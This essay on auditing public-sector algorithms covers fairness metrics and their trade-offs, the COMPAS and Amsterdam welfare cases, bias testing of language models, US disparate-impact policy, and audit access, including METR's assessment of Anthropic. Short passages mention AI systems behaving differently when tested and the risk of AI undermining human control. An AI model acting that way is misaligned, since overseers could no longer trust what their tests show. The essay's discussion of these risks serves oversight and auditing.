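| Innocent claimants flagged (false positives, FP) | 160 | 80 |
| Faulty claims missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Innocent claimants left alone (true negatives, TN) | 640 | 820 |
| All flags | 320 | 160 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a particular result. For flags, it is (TP + FP) / N, where N is the size of the group. This gives 32% for Group A and 16% for Group B. Statistical parity requires these rates to be equal. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. New York City's bias audits of hiring software include this ratio.

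Under the four-fifths rule, the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, generally regards that ratio as evidence of adverse impact when it is below 0.8. Under its guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers.

Employers select people for something good, so the city's nearest equivalent is the share of claimants the system does not flag. That share is 68% in Group A and 84% in Group B, a ratio of 0.81, so the system passes. Comparing the flag rates of 32% and 16% instead would give a ratio of 0.5. A system also passes easily when it flags few people. If it flagged 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the ratio of people not flagged would be 0.98.

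Error rates depend on who was innocent. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is 20% in Group A and 8.9% in Group B, so the system flags innocent people in Group A 2.25 times as often. The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is 20% in both. Equal error rates, also called error rate balance, would require both rates to match across groups.

Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 50% for both groups. Calibration is a similar requirement that applies to every score rather than only to flags. If 30% of the people in Group A who score 7 have faulty claims, 30% of those in Group B who score 7 should too. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision above a given cut-off, because one group may have more of its members scoring far above it.

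All these measures compare groups, and a system can satisfy them while treating two similar people very differently. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), addresses this. For any two claimants *x* and *y*, it requires

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*),

where M(*x*) is how the system treats *x*, D is the distance between two treatments, and d is how much the two claimants differ in ways that matter to the decision. The difficulty lies in choosing d. Somebody has to decide whether two families with the same income but different numbers of past addresses are alike.

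Counterfactual fairness, from a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues, requires that a claimant would have had the same chance of a flag if they had belonged to another group. For a claimant with characteristics *x* in group *a*, and any other group *b*,

P(flag if group were *a* | *x*, *a*) = P(flag if group were *b* | *x*, *a*).

A proper test of whether a system treats nationalities fairly would change the nationality on a claim, along with the facts that nationality affects, such as how long the person has worked in the country, and then score the claim again. If the auditor changes only the nationality, a system that isn't given nationality will always pass, even if it relies on those other facts. To decide what else to change, the auditor needs a causal model of how nationality shapes the rest of a person's life, and experts may disagree about that model.

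The measures also require different evidence. Selection rates require only a list of flags and each person's group, and precision requires the results of investigations. For error rates, the auditor needs to know how many of the uninvestigated claims were faulty, which takes random checks, and needs enough cases. Even if the auditor knew which of the 2,000 claims were faulty, the gap of 11 percentage points in false positive rates would have a margin of error of about three points. With only 200 claims, the margin would be nearly 11 points, and the real gap could be close to zero.

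### Why the measures conflict

The city's system has equal precision across groups and catches an equal share of each group's faulty claims, but its false positive rates are very unequal because the groups' base rates differ. Let *p* be a group's base rate and TPR the share of its faulty claims that the system catches, which is one minus the false negative rate.

1. A group of N people has *p*N faulty claims, of which the system catches TPR × *p*N.
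2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × *p*N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group has (1 − *p*)N innocent people. Dividing the false positives by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that equal precision and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20% for Group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.9% for Group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it makes Group A's rate 2.25 times Group B's. Group A has more faulty claims, so the system produces more false flags, which are spread over fewer innocent people.

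The city could equalise something else, but it would have to give something up.

| What the city makes equal | How | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and the share of faulty claims caught | Keep the present system | Innocent people in Group A remain 2.25 times as likely to get a flag |
| Both error rates | Flag 100 more innocent people in Group B | Precision in Group B falls from 50% to 31%, and nobody in Group A is better off |
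| Precision and false positive rates | Drop five of every nine flags in Group A at random | The system catches 71 of Group A's 200 faulty claims instead of 160 |

The conflict in Chouldechova's identity disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never flags an innocent person.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores. It sets three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the property the system looks for, and equal average scores across the groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases approximately holds. The proof applies however the scores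 are produced, including when a caseworker rates claims by hand.

These results show that the gap can't be zero on every measure, but better data can still narrow it. If better data raised the city's precision from 50% to 80%, and the system still caught 80% of faulty claims, the false positive rates would be 5% and 2.2%. The ratio would still be 2.25, but the gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to under three, and the system would flag 120 fewer innocent people in Group A.

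Part of the difference in base rates may also reflect where past investigators looked, which is another reason for random checks.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe product used in American courts to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched the scores to court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

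In 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk and 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

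Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own tables support this. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and concluded that it had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS.

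The two sides had mostly been measuring different things. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had roughly equal precision at the cut-offs people cared about, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Some imbalance was unavoidable because 51% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 39% of white defendants.

Unequal base rates don't account for the whole gap. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity gives a false positive rate 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The base rates contribute a factor of 1.63, and slightly better precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. The remaining factor, 1.38, arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. If it had flagged the same share in both groups, the ratio would have been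 about 1.4. An auditor who is told that the gap is mathematically inevitable should ask how much of it the mathematics explains.

An arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. If police in Broward County arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, COMPAS could be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. None of the statistics in the dispute could reveal this, because all of them were calculated using arrests as the measure of who reoffended.

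### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam tried almost exactly what the imaginary city is doing. It began work on a system called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more of the applications with errors. The best accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Both come from a joint investigation for which the city released its code and ran the journalists' tests on data it couldn't legally share.

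The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. The developers also tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

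For its main test the city chose the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, FP / N. It wanted groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only innocent people in the denominator. The model's first version gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
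| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the second because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. By the city's chosen measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, even though nationality had been left out of the model.

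The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they deploy a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for cases that hadn't. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and a justified investigation. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

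In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Some of the 22% gap could be chance, given the small number of applications. The model also increased the number of investigations, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. That comparison is less certain because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot.

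The training data explains part of the failure. More than half the cases in it had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model didn't discriminate. The city said the cost was about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

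Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in itself. He has a point, since a model should be compared with the process it would replace. But a model that is no better than the staff, costs more and leads to more investigations still fails that comparison.

The episode is good evidence that a system can pass a fairness test on old data and fail in use. It also shows that correcting bias against one group may hurt another. Reweighting by nationality widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city hadn't examined. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The proofs rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once.

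### Which error matters most, and who decides

Investigators have a good reason to care most about precision. If flags are right 70% of the time for people in Group A but only 30% of the time for people in Group B, investigators will learn to take Group B's flags less seriously and start treating people differently by group. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument for calibration.

Claimants have a good reason to care more about false positives than about whether flags are equally reliable for everyone. An innocent family wants to know its chance of losing a month's rent, and that chance is more than twice as high in Group A.

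When a system allocates help, false negatives matter most. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of need harmed sick people by passing over them. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high risk, though anyone making such an estimate has to put a value on another person's liberty.

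Statistical training doesn't equip an auditor to choose between these. In Amsterdam, officials and data scientists made the choice. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, got them to drop some variables, including age, but objected to the whole project, writing in March 2022 that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as "What is bias?" are political and can't be put into a checkbox.

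De Koning replied that the committee would never have accepted any version. Even if that is true, it was a reason to put the disagreement to a vote before spending the money. In the imaginary city, the council that sets the limit on wrongful stops should also choose the fairness measure, after seeing a table like the one for Groups A and B. The auditor should still report the other measures, since a reader may disagree with the council's choice.

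### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Philosophers disagree about whether the gap in false positive rates is a wrong at all or only a symptom that might point to one.

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair system can have unequal error rates. In his thought experiment, each person holds a coin with a known bias. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in another the figures are 60% and 40%. A forecaster who knows every coin's bias, and ignores which room it is in, predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. In the long run, half of all tosses land heads in both rooms, but of the tosses that land tails, the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Nobody could have forecast better or treated the rooms more equally. Hedden concludes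 that of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that equal precision concerns what officials should believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns what they do to people. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the harm of one error against the harm of the other. She treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as proof, because someone may be giving one group's interests less weight.

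Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, distinguishes COMPAS from the city's system, although the two cases look alike. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants, so it erred towards severity with Black defendants and leniency with white defendants. The city's system makes four false positives for every false negative in both groups, so her measure gives no reason to suspect unfairness, even though the system flags innocent people in Group A 2.25 times as often as those in the other group.

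Hedden shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. His argument is less useful to an auditor, because the forecaster in his example knows the true chance of every coin toss, while no benefits office knows the true probabilities for its claimants. Real scores are based on incomplete records made by officials, and an unequal error rate may be the first sign that those records are worse for one group. The auditor should report the gap as something the city must explain, and check whether more data or a different prediction target would narrow it.

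### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

The city could equalise precision and false positive rates by ignoring five of every nine flags in Group A. Two people with identical claims would then face different odds of being investigated because of their group, which many people think a fairness rule should forbid.

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even unintentionally, unless the job requires the practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a company that demanded a high school diploma and a test score for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how it might apply to hiring software.

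In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to retreat from disparate-impact liability. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, states that an American principle guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes".

The fullest defence is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a strong incentive to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. The Office concludes that the EEOC's guidelines, which contain the four-fifths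 rule, are unconstitutional, and that a disparity should count only when it points strongly to intentional discrimination.

The case for testing outcomes is strongest where nobody intends to discriminate. A test of intent would have cleared the hospital software, for example, despite its effect on Black patients. Outcome data also reveal barriers that serve no purpose, like Duke Power's diploma requirement, whatever the employer's intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* accuses the president of misunderstanding the law, and objects that the executive order pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing orders.

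The dangers raised in both arguments are real, and under either view auditors can search for alternatives that work just as well and have less unequal effects. Even on the Office's narrow reading, a worker can win by showing that the employer refused such an alternative. The search needn't involve quotas. For the city, it might mean looking for a model that predicts errors equally well without using the number of past addresses.

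The DOJ opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. This is presumably why former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who stops testing because the federal government has lost interest can still lose in court. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to repeal the guidelines to the White House for review. The official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and repeal in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

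None of this binds a British city, but the Equality Act 2010 still prohibits practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practices are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### Whether auditors should collect sensitive data

An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. People who favour collecting this data can point to Amsterdam's first model, which looked neutral because the city had removed sensitive facts from it, but was still biased. The city found the bias only because it could break down the results by nationality.

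Inferring people's groups from other facts is a poor substitute for knowing them. Suppose the auditor infers each claimant's group from their neighbourhood and misclassifies 20% of each group, with errors unrelated to who was flagged. The measured false positive rates would be 17.6% for Group A and 10.9% for Group B, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.25 to 1.6. This would hide about half of Group A's excess and make the system look fairer than it is.

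Opponents have serious arguments too. A file that links ethnicity to suspected fraud is dangerous if it leaks or if a later government wants it for another purpose. Claimants may reasonably doubt a benefits office's promise to use the file only to protect them. Others object to classifying people by race or ethnicity at all. The Trump administration holds that the law should treat people as individuals, not as components of a group, and that counting them by race encourages decisions based on race.

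US policy is moving towards collecting less demographic data. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies to report their workers' race and sex, and used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports, and in December its commissioners voted 2–1 to end the collection, according to Hsu (2026). By contrast, the EU that summer allowed more organisations to process sensitive data to detect bias.

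Collecting demographic data is easier to justify when the system can do serious harm and the auditor can keep the data away from the people who make decisions. Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists is a useful model. The journalists wrote the tests, the city ran them on the real records, and the city released only totals. As Lighthouse Reports acknowledges, the weakness of this method is that the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. An auditor with a contract could watch the tests run. The imaginary city could ask claimants to volunteer their ethnicity on a separate form after their claim is settled, store the answers where investigators can't open them, and delete them after the audit. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, so the auditor should compare how often the system flags each group before relying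 on the sample.

### What changes with language models

All the group measures so far need a yes-or-no result, or at least a score, and the model that summarises claimants' letters produces neither. Two summaries of the same letter can both be accurate, while one leaves the investigator thinking that the family is desperate and the other that it is coping. The auditor has to define what makes one summary worse than another before measuring anything, which raises the problem of construct validity again.

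Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics demonstrated one fairness test in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. The study then compared the summaries' sentiment, word choice and themes. Because only the gender differed between the two versions, any systematic difference between the summaries must come from it.

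Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures, while Google's Gemma showed the largest. Gemma's summaries of men dwelt more on physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. Since councils allocate care by need, a woman could get less help because of how her summary is worded. The study didn't follow anyone's care, so it doesn't show that this happened, and both models date from 2024. But the method works on any model, and the difference between two products from the same year is a good reason to test the one the city is buying.

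For the letter summariser, the auditor could swap names and pronouns in a few hundred letters and check whether each summary keeps the facts an investigator needs, such as an illness or a child at home. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should summarise each version of a letter several times. A difference between the swapped versions is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same version.

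Swapping has limits. Changing the name at the bottom of a letter won't remove what its hesitant English reveals about the writer. Sometimes the summaries ought to differ, as when a letter mentions a pregnancy. The auditor also needs to know what investigators do with the summaries. To find out, the auditor can give investigators matched summaries and record whose payments they would stop. This produces a yes-or-no result, so the group measures apply again, although they still conflict with each other.

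The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful on matters of fact and ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

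There is a fair case for this policy. Officials of every party use these models, and so do citizens who didn't choose them, so a hidden slant would be a kind of official propaganda. The objection is that somebody has to decide what "neutral" means, and under this policy it is the government of the day, which has its own views on which ideas are ideological. The executive order behind the memorandum has a title that isn't neutral, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

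Auditors can test part of the demand with paired prompts. An auditor could ask a model for the best case for raising benefits and the best case for cutting them, then compare how often it refuses, how long its answers are and how many warnings it attaches. This works for questions of value, but on questions of fact the evidence may heavily favour one side, and a model that gave both sides equal room would be misleading. The memorandum gives no rule for cases where truth and neutrality conflict, so an agency that wants an audit will have to write its own.

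## Getting access and judging transparency

To run the fairness tests, the auditor needs the training records, the scores on old claims and a way to put altered claims through the software. The software company replies that it is already transparent because its website has a twelve-page description of the product. That description is no use to the auditor, or to a claimant who wants to know why their payment stopped in March.

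### Three demands behind one word

Verma and colleagues distinguish between transparency (information about a system's design, data and use is available), explainability (people can understand how the system works) and auditability (someone independent can check it against a standard). An auditor can check a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, as long as the records exist and the auditor is given access to them.

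For the city, it helps to sort the demands by who is asking.

| Demand | Who needs it | What they must be able to see | How the auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Residents, journalists and councillors | That the city scores claims, for what purpose, with what data, and how often it is wrong | Pick systems from the city's purchase records and look for each one in what the city has published, then check the published statements against the live system |
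| Explanation | The claimant | The main reasons for her own result, in words she can act on | Change the facts that the letter gives as reasons and see whether the result changes. Ask claimants what they would do after reading the letter |
| Access | The auditor | Whatever evidence the criteria call for, secret or not | Keep a log of every request, the date of the reply and what the company held back |

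The Nolan principle of openness covers only the top row. A city could publish all its source code without helping the claimant understand its decision, or explain the decision to her clearly in a letter while refusing the auditor any access. An audit report that gives a single score for transparency will hide these differences.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

At a minimum, an auditor needs to be able to send the system claims or letters and read its responses, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Queries work on any type of model, and they let the auditor try cases that haven't come up yet. Software is also easier to question than an official, because the auditor can repeat the same question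 500 times. But the paper goes too far when it describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a system may behave differently when someone is testing it.

Queries can prove that a fault exists but are much worse at proving that it doesn't. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 randomly chosen summaries of claimants' letters and find no leaked details. If the true leak rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%. The clean result is therefore compatible with as many as 24 leaks in 40,000 summaries. It also applies only to letters like those in the sample, not to deliberate attempts to make the model reveal something.

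In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should be able to do more than query a model. An auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs will cause trouble, and learns little about the cause of any fault they find. With access to the numbers set during training and the calculations between input and output, the auditor can work out which changes to an input, such as a letter, would push the model most strongly towards leaking information. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a behaviour the company suppressed comes back easily.

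If the city's scoring model is simple, the auditor can answer some questions directly from its internals, such as how many points each past address adds to a claimant's score. Internals are good evidence of what a model relies on and what someone could make it do. But large language models are still hard to interpret, so an auditor who looks inside one and finds no hidden rule hasn't shown that there is none.

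Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The city's auditor could use it to learn which neighbourhoods the old investigations came from, and whether the claims in the company's accuracy test had also been in the training data. It might also show that the company tested eleven versions and advertised the best score, which querying the model could not reveal. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

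The records often don't exist. According to Verma and colleagues, people in the industry tend to see documenting data as slow and optional, and developers move between several projects. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs, but those duties don't apply yet. If the company has no record of why it chose its training data, the auditor should report that as a finding, because an explanation written years later is poor evidence of the original decision.

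Interviews and governance papers support conclusions about how the organisation behaves. Minutes might record that a committee "discussed" wrongful flags, while an engineer remembers warning the committee and being overruled. For companies that build frontier models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, staff interviews and even details of how the company divides its computing power, in proportion to the scope of the audit. Interviews are bad evidence of error rates. People are also careful about what they say when their manager might hear of it, so the auditor should put the same question to two people separately and then ask for any emails that support their answers.

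Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. A list of the access auditors were given and the access they were refused would take half a page. Britain's new consortium, which is due to map what information auditors need, could make such a list standard.

### Letting someone look without giving secrets away

The software company has some good reasons to refuse access. A rival could copy its model, a fraudster could use the scoring rules, and the old letters contain details of other people's illnesses and debts. But companies already show secrets to outsiders when they have to. Brundage and colleagues give as examples financial auditors, potential buyers of the business, testing laboratories, and penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems.

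The oldest arrangement is on-site inspection, in which the auditor reads the code or runs tests on the company's own machines and takes away only notes and results. This is slow, and the company can see which files the auditor examines. Casper and colleagues also discuss a technical version, in which the auditor tests the model's internals through an interface that prevents anyone from downloading them.

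A non-disclosure agreement allows more material to be taken off site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict agreement. They also mention having an AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. That might work, but the auditor would depend on the AI's summary, and should first test the AI on documents that both sides can read.

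Any such agreement could protect the company's reputation along with its secrets. The city could prevent much of this in the contract. The agreement would cover only named categories of material, such as model weights and claimants' letters, and never the auditor's verdict. Despite the agreement, the auditor could tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a danger to claimants. The company would have, say, 15 working days to object to a draft, after which the auditor could publish.

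Redaction happens after the auditor has written the report. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditee's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company may correct factual errors but may not influence the conclusions. That is a sound rule, but at present the company usually decides what counts as a secret. Most access contracts are one-offs, and outsiders rarely see their terms, even though publishing them would give competitors nothing useful.

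### Whether publication is enough

Brundage and colleagues hold that openness to the public can't by itself justify trust in the leading AI companies, because many of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential and take expertise to understand. They propose that an independent expert examine the confidential information and publish a conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the same reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and METR would publish its results.

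The opposing worry is that when the public can't inspect an audit, residents who used to take the company's word now have to take the auditor's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a version of this argument about the risk that people lose control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She argues that outsiders need much more published evidence.

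Cotra gives several reasons for publishing it. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could contribute, and they would suffer from a disaster but gain less than company staff do from moving faster. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, because they can't tell whether an evaluator was tough or friendly to the company if they see only its verdict.

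The two positions are closer than they look. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. What she doesn't want readers to take on trust is the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Brundage and colleagues, for their part, want standardised reports that set out the reasoning behind each conclusion. (Three METR employees are among the many authors of that paper, so people at METR have argued both sides.)

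Most of the remaining disagreement is about how settled the subject is. Investors can rely on a company's audited accounts without seeing the invoices because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue. The city's wrongful flags are a somewhat similar case. Once the council has fixed the definition and the limit, an honest auditor has little to interpret, and the public misses little if the claim files stay private. When two competent experts could disagree about the same evidence, readers learn much less from a verdict alone.

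### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A few weeks after Cotra's essay, METR finished an assessment that tests both views by examining how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

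METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they were from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't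 discuss.

The episode supports Brundage and colleagues in one important way, because the private documents gave a different impression from the public ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI's acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have drawn a different conclusion from 1.97.

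In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that view with any confidence.

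The same assessment also supports the critics. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Cotra wants readers to see the evidence for themselves in cases like this.

Readers can examine and dispute the evidence that METR did publish. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.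 A sceptic can use those numbers to argue for 1.4, but nobody outside can argue properly about the 80%, or about whatever hidden evidence persuaded METR that two was about right.

The critics are correct that trust has moved from Anthropic to METR, but saying that it has only moved is too strong. METR had no fee to protect, disagreed with the company in public, and told readers where the gaps were. Those are reasons to trust its word over the company's, but weaker reasons to trust its judgement on an unsettled question. The public is now relying on that judgement for the most important parts.

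How much control a contract gives a company over a review matters less than whether the company uses it. METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither. In the November assessment, METR had explicit rights to disclose redactions but still lost most of its best evidence.

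Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and technology committee, wrote to Anthropic in November to ask for the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

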